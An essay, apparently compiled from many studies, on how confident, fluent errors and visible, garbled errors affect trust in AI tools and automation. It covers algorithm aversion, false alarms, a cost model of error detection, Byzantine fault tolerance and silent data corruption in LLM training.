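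The twin made the confident witness's error understandable, and his rating recovered almost completely, though not fully as it had in the 2008 experiment. A confident error may therefore reduce trust slightly even when the speaker had every reason to be confident. The hesitant witness's rating hardly changed throughout.

The security footage instead lowered the confident witness's rating by more than a point, leaving him below the hesitant witness. He had been right, but participants cared whether he had been in a position to know.

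This result matters for tools whose errors reveal how they work. If a model repeats a false date from a normally reliable encyclopedia, readers can see why it was confident, as they could with the twin. An invented film in a bibliography is more like the security footage, because it makes even the genuine references look like lucky guesses.

### Sounding sure and saying so

Most of these speakers put their confidence into words or numbers. In ordinary life, people more often show it by speaking loudly, sitting back or interrupting. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues found in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019) that listeners often don't hold this kind of overconfidence against the speaker.

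In one experiment, 444 online participants guessed emotions from photographs of faces, then chose a partner whose score would count with theirs towards a prize draw. Some read statements from two candidates. The confident one wrote that he had done better than the vast majority of people, and the cautious one wrote that he had probably scored below average. Others watched short videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident candidate spread his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly.

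After participants learned that both candidates had scored below average, the share choosing the confident candidate fell from 68% to 40% among those who had read the statements, but barely changed, from 69% to 67%, among those who had watched the videos. Tenney and colleagues got similar results with female actors and with candidates whom participants met in person.

They attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A test score can refute the statement "I did better than most", but it can't refute a confident posture, such as arms spread over two chairs, because posture makes no specific claim. In another experiment, both candidates denied having been confident about the task. Participants found the confident candidate's denial much more believable if he had shown his confidence only through his manner than if he had put it into words (3.63 against 2.33 on a six-point scale).

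A further experiment ruled out the possibility that people can't resist a confident manner. All participants watched the same videos of two candidates giving their names and tapping answers into a tablet, one nodding firmly and the other hesitating. Some participants thought the candidates were doing the emotion task, and others thought they were rating products. After the poor scores came out, support for the confident candidate fell from 83% to 47% among those who thought he was doing the emotion task, but only from 77% to 63% among those who thought he was rating products. His confident manner counted against him when people could connect it to the task he had done badly.

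A language model's expression of confidence usually falls somewhere between the written statement of certainty and the spread arms. The model will state that a film came out in 2008 without adding that it is certain, so the unhedged wording conveys the confidence. But unlike a posture, that wording makes a claim that someone can check.

The closest match is an experiment in which 302 students judged two business advisers on video. Each adviser announced two decisions, such as adding a product line, and for each adviser one decision turned out to be good and the other disastrous. The confident adviser sounded sure of both decisions, while the cautious adviser sounded sure of only one. Some students heard the announcements. Others watched without sound, so they saw only the advisers' general manner. A third group heard the announcements and also read statements of how confident each adviser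 was.

| What students had to go on | Confident adviser, before and after | Cautious adviser, before and after | Share who believed the confident adviser about a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner, without sound | 4.44 → 3.50 | 3.67 → 3.53 | 57% |
| Decisions announced in a sure or unsure voice | 4.62 → 3.22 | 3.31 → 3.45 | 38% |
| The same, with confidence also stated in writing | 4.25 → 3.14 | 3.45 → 3.49 | 32% |

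Only the middle row resembles a chatbot's answer. In that case, the confident adviser lost his lead, and most students preferred to believe the cautious one about a new decision. The final gap between the two advisers' ratings was small and fell just short of statistical significance. On this evidence, we should expect a model's plain assertions to backfire when they prove false, though perhaps slightly less reliably than explicit claims of certainty.

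The effect may be weaker for a model than for the adviser, because the students could compare a sure voice with an unsure one. If a model writes everything in the same tone, experienced users may stop reading anything into it, and the tone would then not lead them to expect a correct answer. New users, and readers who don't know that a model wrote the text, won't have learned to discount the tone.

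Deniability also depends on who is speaking. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes lets the company say afterwards that it warned users, even though the notice doesn't help anyone find the mistake. A government that publishes a plan under its own name has put its authority behind the plan's references, so it will find it harder to say that it never vouched for them.

### A betting game with an AI

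Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how confident errors affect trust in an AI. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a percentage showing its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were right. Because the questions rested on invented premises, participants could not look anything up or use what they already knew, and had to rely on the percentage and their experience of the AI so far.

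For the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. The AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A second group had the same AI, except that it got questions 11 to 15 wrong with confidence between 70% and 100%. In a third group, the AI got those five questions right, but with confidence of only 10% to 40%.

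The control group bet about 7 cents on average, and the group that saw the confident errors bet about 5. When the researchers compared the same people's bets before and after the errors, they estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Bets also fell in the group that saw hesitant correct answers, but by less.

Participants could bet on an answer being wrong, so a low bet meant that they no longer knew how to read the AI's confidence percentage, which is narrower than losing trust in its answers. After the five errors, they won an average of 4.0 cents per question, against 5.2 in the control group. The hesitant correct answers reduced winnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

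Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
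| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

A single confident error did not reduce bets significantly. The damage grew with the number of errors up to five, then levelled off. After five errors, participants' judgement recovered, from 86% of answers judged correctly up to question 40 to 90% after it, but their bets stayed where they were. They trusted the AI less than its renewed reliability warranted and lost money by being too cautious. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" here means that trust did not return within a few minutes. The researchers note that the effect might be weaker for people who use a tool only occasionally.

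The distrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the AI made confident errors only on mathematics questions or only on trivia, participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents for that type of question and by 0.53 cents for the other.

These results fit the presumption of calibration well, but they don't show that a few polished errors cost more trust than many visible ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues compare confident errors with hesitant correct answers when they conclude that confident errors do more harm. The control group offers a closer comparison. It saw about 18 wrong answers in 60, all with fairly low confidence, and went on betting more than the group that had seen five confident errors. People evidently tolerate a tool that is often wrong if they get some warning.

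Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of confidence. The control group's AI would have got only one or two of those five questions wrong, so some of the five confident errors were additional errors. A fairer test would have given another group five hesitant errors in the same place. Also, a low percentage next to an answer warns readers that it may be wrong, which is different from readers recognising an error for themselves.

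In the city-guessing experiments by Li and colleagues, by contrast, participants lost as much trust in the AI when its confidence scores were too low as when they were too high. But those scores were off by only about ten percentage points, which is a milder experience than losing five bets in a row.

### Harm, blame and repair

Confidence may not be the only reason polished errors damage trust. An error that nobody notices in time can also do more harm. Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, studied how users' trust in an automated decision aid changed with its recommendations. Wrong recommendations reduced trust more than right ones increased it, but they reduced it less when they did not harm the final result.

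In the follow-up, *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle showed 75 people a series of images and later asked them to pick out the ones they had seen. In each of 40 trials, participants chose an image, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and rated their trust in the aid. The ratings showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge advice by its outcome instead of its quality.

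Outcome bias should lead people to judge polished errors more harshly, even when the errors don't sound especially confident, because their consequences can be worse. A viewer who sees "lepl on" in a subtitle works out that it means "lemon" and carries on, but an official who accepts a false reference may publish it and have to correct it publicly. The face-recognition experiment that Martindale and Carpuat cite fits this prediction, but the language museum results do not, since visitors were as willing to reuse a misleading translator as a clumsy one.

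Once an error has done harm, people also ask what kind of failing caused it. Researchers who study trust at work distinguish breaches of competence, in which someone lacks skill or knowledge, from breaches of integrity, in which someone breaks a principle such as honesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) had participants judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial if she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better if she was accused of misfiling on purpose. People seem to accept that a capable accountant can slip once, but they take a single dishonest act as a sign of character, and an apology confirms the act.

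An invented reference could count as a breach of competence or of honesty. A reader may think that an overworked official forgot to check, or that someone passed off a machine's guesses as research. Denial is little use when anyone can search for the missing source, so the institution will probably do best to apologise and show that it was careless, not dishonest. That will be harder if it has hidden its use of AI, because readers will then have reason to doubt its honesty as well as its competence.

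## When do visible errors do more damage?

People often give up on a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes smaller mistakes than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) illustrates this with a traffic jam. A driver who chooses a detour and arrives twenty minutes late will usually dismiss the mistake, but may stop trusting a GPS that recommended the same detour. If people react to most tools this way, frequent visible errors should badly damage trust.

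The researchers tested the idea in five experiments. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done, using data from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same kind of data. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

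The model was the better choice, worth $1.78 on average against $1.38. But people who had seen its results chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform them. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, and when they predicted how American states rank by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing a human forecaster's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

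Part of the lost trust was a sensible correction, but seeing the errors also put some people off a model they still believed was better than they were. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen only the model's results expected about 15, still more than they expected to get right themselves. The true figure was 6. Among people who thought the model would rank more states exactly right than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with only 55% of those who had.

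Unlike a garbled subtitle, though, a forecast that a student will finish in the 78th percentile looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Participants knew about the errors because the researchers printed the true result beside each forecast, so the experiments in effect used polished errors that were always detected. The results show that a tool loses users when its errors are exposed, but not that it loses more users with garbled output than with plausible output. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms much more willingly when the errors stay unseen.

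### How general is algorithm aversion?

Dietvorst and colleagues ran their largest experiment because similar studies had given them weaker results. It repeated a smaller experiment in which the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform human forecasts (p = 0.11). The effect was clear in the larger experiment.

Other researchers have found the opposite preference, called algorithm appreciation, in which people favour an algorithm's judgement over a person's. The two findings may be compatible, because participants in the 2015 experiments had more confidence in the model than in the human forecaster unless they had seen the model err.

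When a named expert stands between a tool and the public, the expert may take most of the blame for a failure. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, all three measures of trust in the technician fell, while trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two changes differed from each other, so this evidence is only suggestive.

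In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to frequent errors by a generative tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from written instructions, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could compare each result with a sketch of the intended diagram. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

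Participants bid an average of 27 cents to use the tool after it made one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they expected it to keep making errors at the same rate, the chance to use it was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so its value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. Participants don't seem to have overreacted to frequent errors, although having to write their own instructions for the tool gave them another reason to bid low.

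### Failing at something easy

Which task a tool fails at may matter more than how often it fails. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid, which missed easy targets for some people and only difficult ones for others. Those who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less, disagreed with it more even on the difficult searches, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites this work as evidence that people underestimate the reliability of detectors that fail on images that look easy.

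This is a problem for tools with visible errors, because those errors tend to look stupid. People can usually recognise an error unaided only if they could have done the task themselves. Anyone who can hear knows that "lepl on" is not what the presenter said. An error in a legal argument or a translation from a language the reader doesn't know is harder to see, and a reader who does learn of it may think the task was hard.

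It makes sense to judge another person more harshly for an easy mistake. Suppose the pensions office hires a clerk who is equally likely to be good or poor. Good clerks get 1% of simple sums and 30% of difficult cases wrong, while poor clerks get 10% and 60% wrong. If the new clerk makes a mistake, the odds that the clerk is poor are 2 to 1 if it was on a difficult case and 10 to 1 if it was in a simple sum.

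Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to machines. People assume that a single underlying ability determines how well a machine does at every task in a field, and that the tasks people find hard are also hard for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write perceived difficulty as λδ<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)δ<sub>A</sub>, where δ<sub>H</sub> is a task's difficulty for humans, δ<sub>A</sub> is its difficulty for the AI, and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, people judge the AI entirely by human standards.

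Both assumptions can fail. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it got about a fifth of the problems wrong whether people found them easy or hard. A mistake on an easy problem therefore revealed no more about its ability than a mistake on a hard one, yet participants predicting its answers lowered their expectations more after an easy mistake. On the assumption that an AI has a single ability, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

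That chatbot is long out of date, and newer models make different mistakes, but the inference is still unsound for any model whose weaknesses differ from a person's. It is more reasonable when the tool has failed at the task an office wants it for. For example, a program that can't add is no use to an office that needs it for arithmetic, even if it writes well.

Someone who judges a tool by a single ability tends to adopt it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people make 60 choices between a human and an AI. On one set of problems, humans were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%. On a harder set, humans were right 23% of the time and the AI still 66%, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the harder set. Participants then chose a policy for a final batch. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants used it for both sets and 55%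 chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% used it for both and 73% chose the best policy. An institution that makes the same mistake might respond to one embarrassing error by banning a tool from work it does well, or to one impressive result by buying it for everything.

The most direct evidence that glaring errors reduce trust more comes from the economists' field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Dewey sometimes misunderstood a question and answered a different one. The researchers paired real conversations whose answers parents had rated equally useless, but one much less reasonable than the other. They give the hypothetical example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat is unhelpful but still about car seats, whereas advice on brands of baby food is absurd.

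About 450 current or expecting parents saw the more reasonable errors, and about as many saw the absurd ones. Trust fell 75% more among those who saw the absurd errors. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over links to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% used it, compared with 3.3%. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so the absurd errors discouraged people from using a good tool.

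This counts against the hypothesis, because the errors that looked more like good answers did less damage. But both kinds were obviously useless to the parent who asked, and neither led anyone to act on false information. A fluent, confident failure would be more like recommending a car seat that does not exist.

Anthis and colleagues did not find a clear penalty for mistakes on easy tasks. In their experiment, people who had seen the AI fail at simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and people who had seen it fail at complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of strengths if they can see what it is. In an unplanned analysis, seeing five mistakes on simple diagrams did lower bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. The penalty may therefore shrink as people get used to tools with uneven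 abilities.

### Alarms that go off for nothing

A warning system can raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong, or it can miss a real problem. False alarms soon become obvious because whoever responds finds nothing there. A miss is closer to a polished failure, because a fire alarm is silent both when it has missed a fire and when there is no fire.

False alarms can greatly outnumber real ones even when the system is accurate. Suppose a hospital monitor covers 10,000 hours of patient care, of which 10 contain an emergency. It detects 9 of the 10 and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other hours, or about 100 times. The monitor is right in 99% of all hours, yet only one alarm in twelve is real. Nurses who have answered a dozen alarms and found one patient in trouble have good reason to finish what they are doing before answering the next. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence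 User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of computer-security analysts titled *99% False Positives*.

An operator who knows that the monitor can miss an emergency develops a different habit, checking the patient's pulse and blood pressure even when no alarm sounds. This takes time away from other work but gives the operator a second chance to notice trouble. In an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey with an aid for diagnosing faults in a technical system, failures affected people's trust and complacency more strongly than correct recommendations did. Frequent false alarms make people slower to respond, so they may respond too late to a real one. A language model that attached a warning to every answer would have the same problem.

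False alarms may not always damage trust more than misses do. Madhavan and colleagues also compared the two types of error and found similar effects. The difference probably depends on how each error affects the operator. A false alarm that someone can dismiss with a glance is a small nuisance, but one that makes a crew evacuate a building is much more disruptive.

Freel and colleagues measured the effect of a single false alarm. They had 364 people work with an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. Each saw 14 pictures. For most participants, the classifier labelled one harmless picture as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The other participants saw no mistakes. A separate group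 of 117 people had already judged which mistakes of this kind were severe.

Trust averaged 3.35 on a five-point scale after a mild mistake at the end and 2.72 after a severe one. Among the military operators, a severe mistake at the end left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Another distrusted the classifier because the mistake could have killed people and a human would not have made it, so their distrust reflected both the possible harm and the ease of the task.

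The same mistake lowered trust by 0.55 points among the social media moderators, but the drop was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that visible errors matter only in high-stakes work, because the researchers divided participants into 16 groups of about 23 people, too few to measure a drop of half a point reliably.

Participants rated their trust after the last picture, so those who saw the mistake at the end had no chance to see the classifier recover. One participant who saw a mistake on the first picture wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Trust returned just as quickly after the garbled passage in Martindale and Carpuat's translation experiment. In daily use, people usually keep seeing new results, so much of the damage from a visible error may be temporary, unless someone withdraws the tool before trust returns.

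### Severe errors and a good reputation

A good reputation offers some protection against small errors. Manne (2025), in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI*, describes a University at Buffalo experiment in which more than 300 working adults read workplace scenarios where they relied on an AI for decisions. The researchers described the AI either as highly competent or in neutral terms, then told participants it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones.

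*Building Trust in AI* (2025), a conference paper, reports an experiment in which participants were more forgiving of minor errors than major ones, especially if they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply regardless of how the researchers had described the AI. The paper emphasises that describing the AI as competent raised trust and made people more willing to act on its analysis.

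This is compatible with the backlash against confident speakers who turn out to be wrong, since Vullioud and colleagues found that people lost less trust in an adviser they had followed for competence rather than confidence. Gonzalez, one of the Buffalo researchers, still warns firms against overhyping AI, because trust is hard to rebuild once employees feel misled.

The participants in Buffalo learned about the errors from a description, so the experiment can't separate visible errors from polished ones. They also had to imagine their reactions. The results suggest that severity matters for both types of error. A visible error often does little harm because someone catches it in time. But if a machine acts immediately on a wrong signal, everyone may see the error and still be unable to prevent the harm.

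### Being able to correct the output

In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants had to use either all of the model's forecasts, unchanged, or none of them. The follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted change made little difference, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than full control.

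Organisations outside the laboratory also neglect useful algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, but those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey can't show that the algorithms caused the difference, since better-run firms may also be more likely to use them. It also doesn't show that the other firms avoided algorithms because of visible mistakes.

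Being able to edit the output helps more when the errors are visible. An editor can replace "lepl on" with "lemon" in a second, but has no reason to change an invented film that looks like every other entry in the bibliography. People who are allowed to edit a polished text might even trust it more without correcting any important errors.

Visible errors should therefore damage trust most when the task looks easy, when false alarms keep interrupting people, when one mistake can do severe harm, and when users cannot change the output. Severe harm and a lack of control would also make fluent, confident errors more damaging once someone found them. Easy tasks and false alarms apply more to visible errors, because people have to recognise a mistake before they can find it stupid or grow tired of it.

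## Why can an institution live with frequent errors that it can see?

An error that someone catches in time takes only the work of fixing it, but one that nobody catches can do much more damage because people act on it. An institution's total losses therefore depend on the share of errors it catches as well as on how many there are. This gives it an economic reason to keep a tool that makes frequent, obvious errors, even if they irritate everyone who uses it.

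### A simple cost model

The calculation uses the error rate *e*, the detection rate *d* and two costs. Repairing a caught error costs *r*. A missed error costs *L*, which covers all the consequences of acting on it, such as a pension paid at the wrong rate and the letters needed to correct it. The expected cost of errors per output is *e*[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Suppose the pensions office must produce 1,000 documents and can choose between two tools. The numbers are illustrative. A repair costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 100. The "visible" tool gets 20% of documents wrong, but its errors are easy to see, and staff catch 98% of them. The "polished" tool gets 4% wrong, but staff catch 30% of its errors.

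| Per 1,000 documents | Visible tool | Polished tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 196 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 28 |
| Cost of repairs | 196 | 12 |
| Cost of missed errors | 400 | 2,800 |
| Total cost | 596 | 2,812 |

The polished tool makes a fifth as many errors as the other tool, but it leaves seven times as many in the files and costs almost five times as much. The staff would probably think the polished tool is better, since they have to repair only 12 of its errors, compared with 196 of the other tool's.

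The office could also pay someone to check every document from the polished tool against the pension records, at 3 units each. If the checker finds all 40 errors, the office pays 3,000 units for checking and 40 for repairs, or 3,040 in total. That is slightly more than the errors cost without the check, so the office would spend less by letting 28 errors through.

A full check is worth buying only if it costs less per document than *e*(1 − *d*)(*L* − *r*), the amount the office can expect to save by catching errors it would otherwise miss. This amount is 2.77 units for the polished tool and 0.40 for the visible one. Institutional trust, the willingness to use output without redoing the work, makes economic sense when a check costs more than this. At 3 units per check, the office can reasonably trust both tools. If the price fell slightly, to 2.5 units, it would have reason to stop trusting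 the more accurate tool while still trusting the less accurate one.

### How much depends on the stakes

The comparison depends on *L*, the loss from each missed error. Over 1,000 documents, the total loss is 196 + 4*L* units with the visible tool and 12 + 28*L* with the polished one. The totals are equal when *L* is about 7.7, and below that the polished tool has the lower total. An office that uses it for internal meeting notes, where a missed error causes a few minutes' confusion, gains more from fewer repairs than it loses from missed errors.

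The visible tool also loses its advantage when a missed error is extremely expensive. Once *L* passes about 711, even four missed errors cost more than checking every document from the polished tool. An office that checks everything should prefer the tool that leaves less to repair. The visible tool is therefore the best choice only for intermediate stakes, though that range is wide with these numbers.

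The result also assumes that staff catch 98% of the visible errors, which may be too generous. Panko, who studies human error, collected detection rates from many experiments in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). Proofreaders caught 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. If the pensions staff caught only 81% of the visible tool's errors, they would miss 38 and the total cost would rise to 3,962, well above the polished tool's. The visible tool costs less only if staff catch more than about 87% of its errors.

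This is partly an artefact of assigning the same *L* to every missed error. The document's next reader may still recognise a visible error such as "lepl on", so missing one should usually do less harm than missing a polished error.

By the same arithmetic, the polished tool's makers could bring its cost down to 596 by cutting the error rate from 4% to about 0.85%. Or they could leave the error rate as it is and help staff catch 86% of the errors instead of 30%.

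### What a caught error implies about past work

If people catch a share *d* of a tool's errors, they miss (1 − *d*)/*d* errors on average for each one they catch. With the visible tool, they miss one error for every 49 they catch, so a clerk who finds a garbled line can fix it and move on. With the polished tool, they miss 2.3 errors for each one they catch, so a clerk who finds one should suspect that two or three more are already in the files.

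Panko's figures give the following ratios for ordinary human checking:

| What people were checking | Errors caught | Errors missed for each one caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text with simple spelling errors | 81% | 0.2 |
| Text with more complex spelling errors | 66% | 0.5 |
| Spreadsheets | 60% | 0.7 |
| Program code, one inspector | 20–40% | 1.5–4 |

Software companies have code inspected by teams of three or more because one inspector misses so many errors. If each inspector caught a random 30% of the errors, three together would catch 66% and five 83%. Real teams probably gain less, because some errors are hard for everyone. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, more than nine in ten participants missed three of the 14 errors, and nobody found all 14.

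These ratios explain why an institution rechecks its archive after discovering a polished error. The discovery matters because the institution did not know its error rate. If the pensions office had known from the start that 4% of its documents were wrong and that staff caught 30% of the errors, it would have expected 28 errors in its files, and would have learned very little from one more catch. But an office that has never noticed an error may well believe there are none. After one catch, it still can't estimate the rate precisely, but it knows that its belief was wrong and that similar errors could have passed unnoticed.

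Whether the office should reread everything again depends on the stakes. Checking 1,000 old documents costs 3,000 units. With the polished tool, the check would uncover about 28 errors. Catching them would save about as much as the check costs if each error would have cost 100 units, and clearly more if each would have cost 200. With the visible tool, the same check would uncover only about four errors. Newfoundland's education department made a similar choice when it paid a firm to review every reference in its plan, including the genuine ones. Other institutions have had to recheck years of work.

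A steep fall in trust after one polished error can therefore be reasonable. People who react more strongly to an invented reference than to a misspelt one may have a good sense of how many other invented references they have probably missed.

### What a clean record is worth

Institutions often test a new tool by using it for a while and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Suppose the pensions office wants to know whether a tool gets 1% or 10% of documents wrong. It tries the tool on 50 documents, and nobody notices an error. The chance that nobody notices an error in one document is 1 − *de*, so the chance that nobody notices one in all 50 is (1 − *de*)<sup>50</sup>.

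| | If staff catch 98% of errors | If staff catch 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean record when 1% of documents are wrong | 61% | 86% |
| Chance of a clean record when 10% are wrong | 0.6% | 22% |
| How strongly a clean record favours the 1% tool | 106 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

If the office began by thinking the two error rates equally likely, 50 clean documents would make it 99% sure that it had the better tool in the first case, but only 80% sure in the second. It would need about 170 clean documents to be 99% sure in the second case. If nobody could recognise the tool's errors, *d* would be zero and a clean record of any length would be no evidence that the tool was the better one.

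"We've used it for a year without a problem" is therefore good evidence that subtitling software is reliable, but poor evidence that a program that writes bibliographies is. An institution that gives both records the same weight will trust the bibliography program too much, even if it keeps careful records and reasons sensibly from them.

Extremely low error rates are hard to confirm even when every error is visible. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), an essay on storing digital archives, describes a hypothetical system that must keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a century, with a 50% chance that every bit survives. Confirming within a year that a system met this standard would cost about a thousand times as much as the system. Even someone who had built such a system could not prove that it met the standard, so the essay concludes that "scepticism about proposed solutions is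 inevitable."

### Machines that stop and machines that give wrong answers

Computer engineers have long distinguished visible failures from hidden ones. To keep a service running when a machine breaks, they run copies of it on several machines, which all process the same requests in the same order. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) explains how many copies they need.

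When a machine has a "fail-stop" failure, it lets other machines detect the failure and then stops. A machine with a "Byzantine" failure can do anything, including keep running and give wrong answers. Byzantine failures can involve malicious behaviour but don't have to, so a damaged chip can also cause one.

A service needs *t* + 1 machines to survive *t* fail-stop failures, because the last one running still gives correct answers. To survive *t* Byzantine failures, it needs 2*t* + 1 machines, because users have to go by the majority and it takes *t* + 1 right answers to outvote *t* wrong ones. Surviving five failures therefore takes six machines if the failures are fail-stop and eleven if they are Byzantine.

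Fail-stop machines also save work when nothing has gone wrong. A user who only wants to look up a stored value can query a single machine, since any answer it gives is correct. If machines might give wrong answers, users have to compare answers from several every time. Similarly, if a translator sometimes leaves a page blank, an office can send that page to a second translator. If both return fluent pages that contradict each other, the office needs a third opinion or someone who can read the original.

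Majority voting works only if the machines receive the same requests, and faulty machines can interfere with that too. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) studied this harder problem of agreement in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. In their problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also exchange messages. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

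With only three generals, a single traitor can make this impossible. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says he was told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, in which case the first must attack, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. If he always follows the commander's order, a loyal second lieutenant in the same position will too, and a treacherous commander can make one attack while the other retreats.

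It takes 3*t* + 1 generals to withstand *t* traitors, so a single traitor requires four generals. Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier, because each lieutenant can then show the others the order he received.

Extra copies help only if they fail independently, so engineers put them on physically and electrically separate machines. Asking one language model the same question three times does not give an office three independent copies. If the model invented *Schoolyard Games* once, it might do so again, and the invented film could win the vote.

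Schneider thinks it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures but says most applications can assume fail-stop ones. This resembles the cost model's result, in which the extra copies are worth adding when a wrong answer would do enough harm.

### Processors that miscalculate silently

Most software is written as if a processor either works or stops. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Govindaraju and other engineers at Google call this a fiction. They had found "mercurial" processor cores, units that carry out a program's instructions but occasionally gave wrong results with no other sign of a fault. Google found only a few per several thousand machines, but that was enough for its engineers to spend decades of combined working time on the problem.

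*Unreliability At Scale* also describes a case at Facebook, where a program for unpacking compressed files had to calculate each file's size. One core on one machine calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156 (rounded down), although it got 1.1 to the power of 52 right. When the calculated size was 0, the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. Files went missing from a database, and eventually another system reported the data loss. Several teams of engineers had to trace the problem back to the machine, whose own logs showed no errors.

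A zero looks like any other file size, so the error looked like a normal result when it happened. It became visible only later and elsewhere, as missing files, after it had done harm. Engineers who saw that files were missing had no particular reason to suspect a processor.

One of Google's mercurial cores made encryption errors that its own decryption cancelled out. Text that the core both encrypted and decrypted came back intact, so a test that used only that core would have found nothing wrong. When another core tried to decrypt text that the faulty core had encrypted, the result was gibberish.

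### Frequent crashes and rare corruption

Companies that train large language models encounter both kinds of failure in the same project, which makes the damage from each easier to compare. Training runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a "checkpoint", so a crash loses only the work done since the last checkpoint.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Meta attributed only six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results with no error signal, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

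At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, an automated system identified more than 38,000 failures with clear error messages in three months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers typically detected such failures in about a minute and found the source in another 2 to 15 minutes. By contrast, one case of silent corruption took more than eight hours of testing to trace to the faulty machines. Despite these failures, the company kept one three-month job on 9,600 chips productive 97% of the time.

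ByteDance also recorded about 6,000 "implicit" failures, which lacked a clear signal of their cause. Most were jobs that had stopped making progress. Engineers can see that a job has stalled without knowing which of thousands of machines is responsible.

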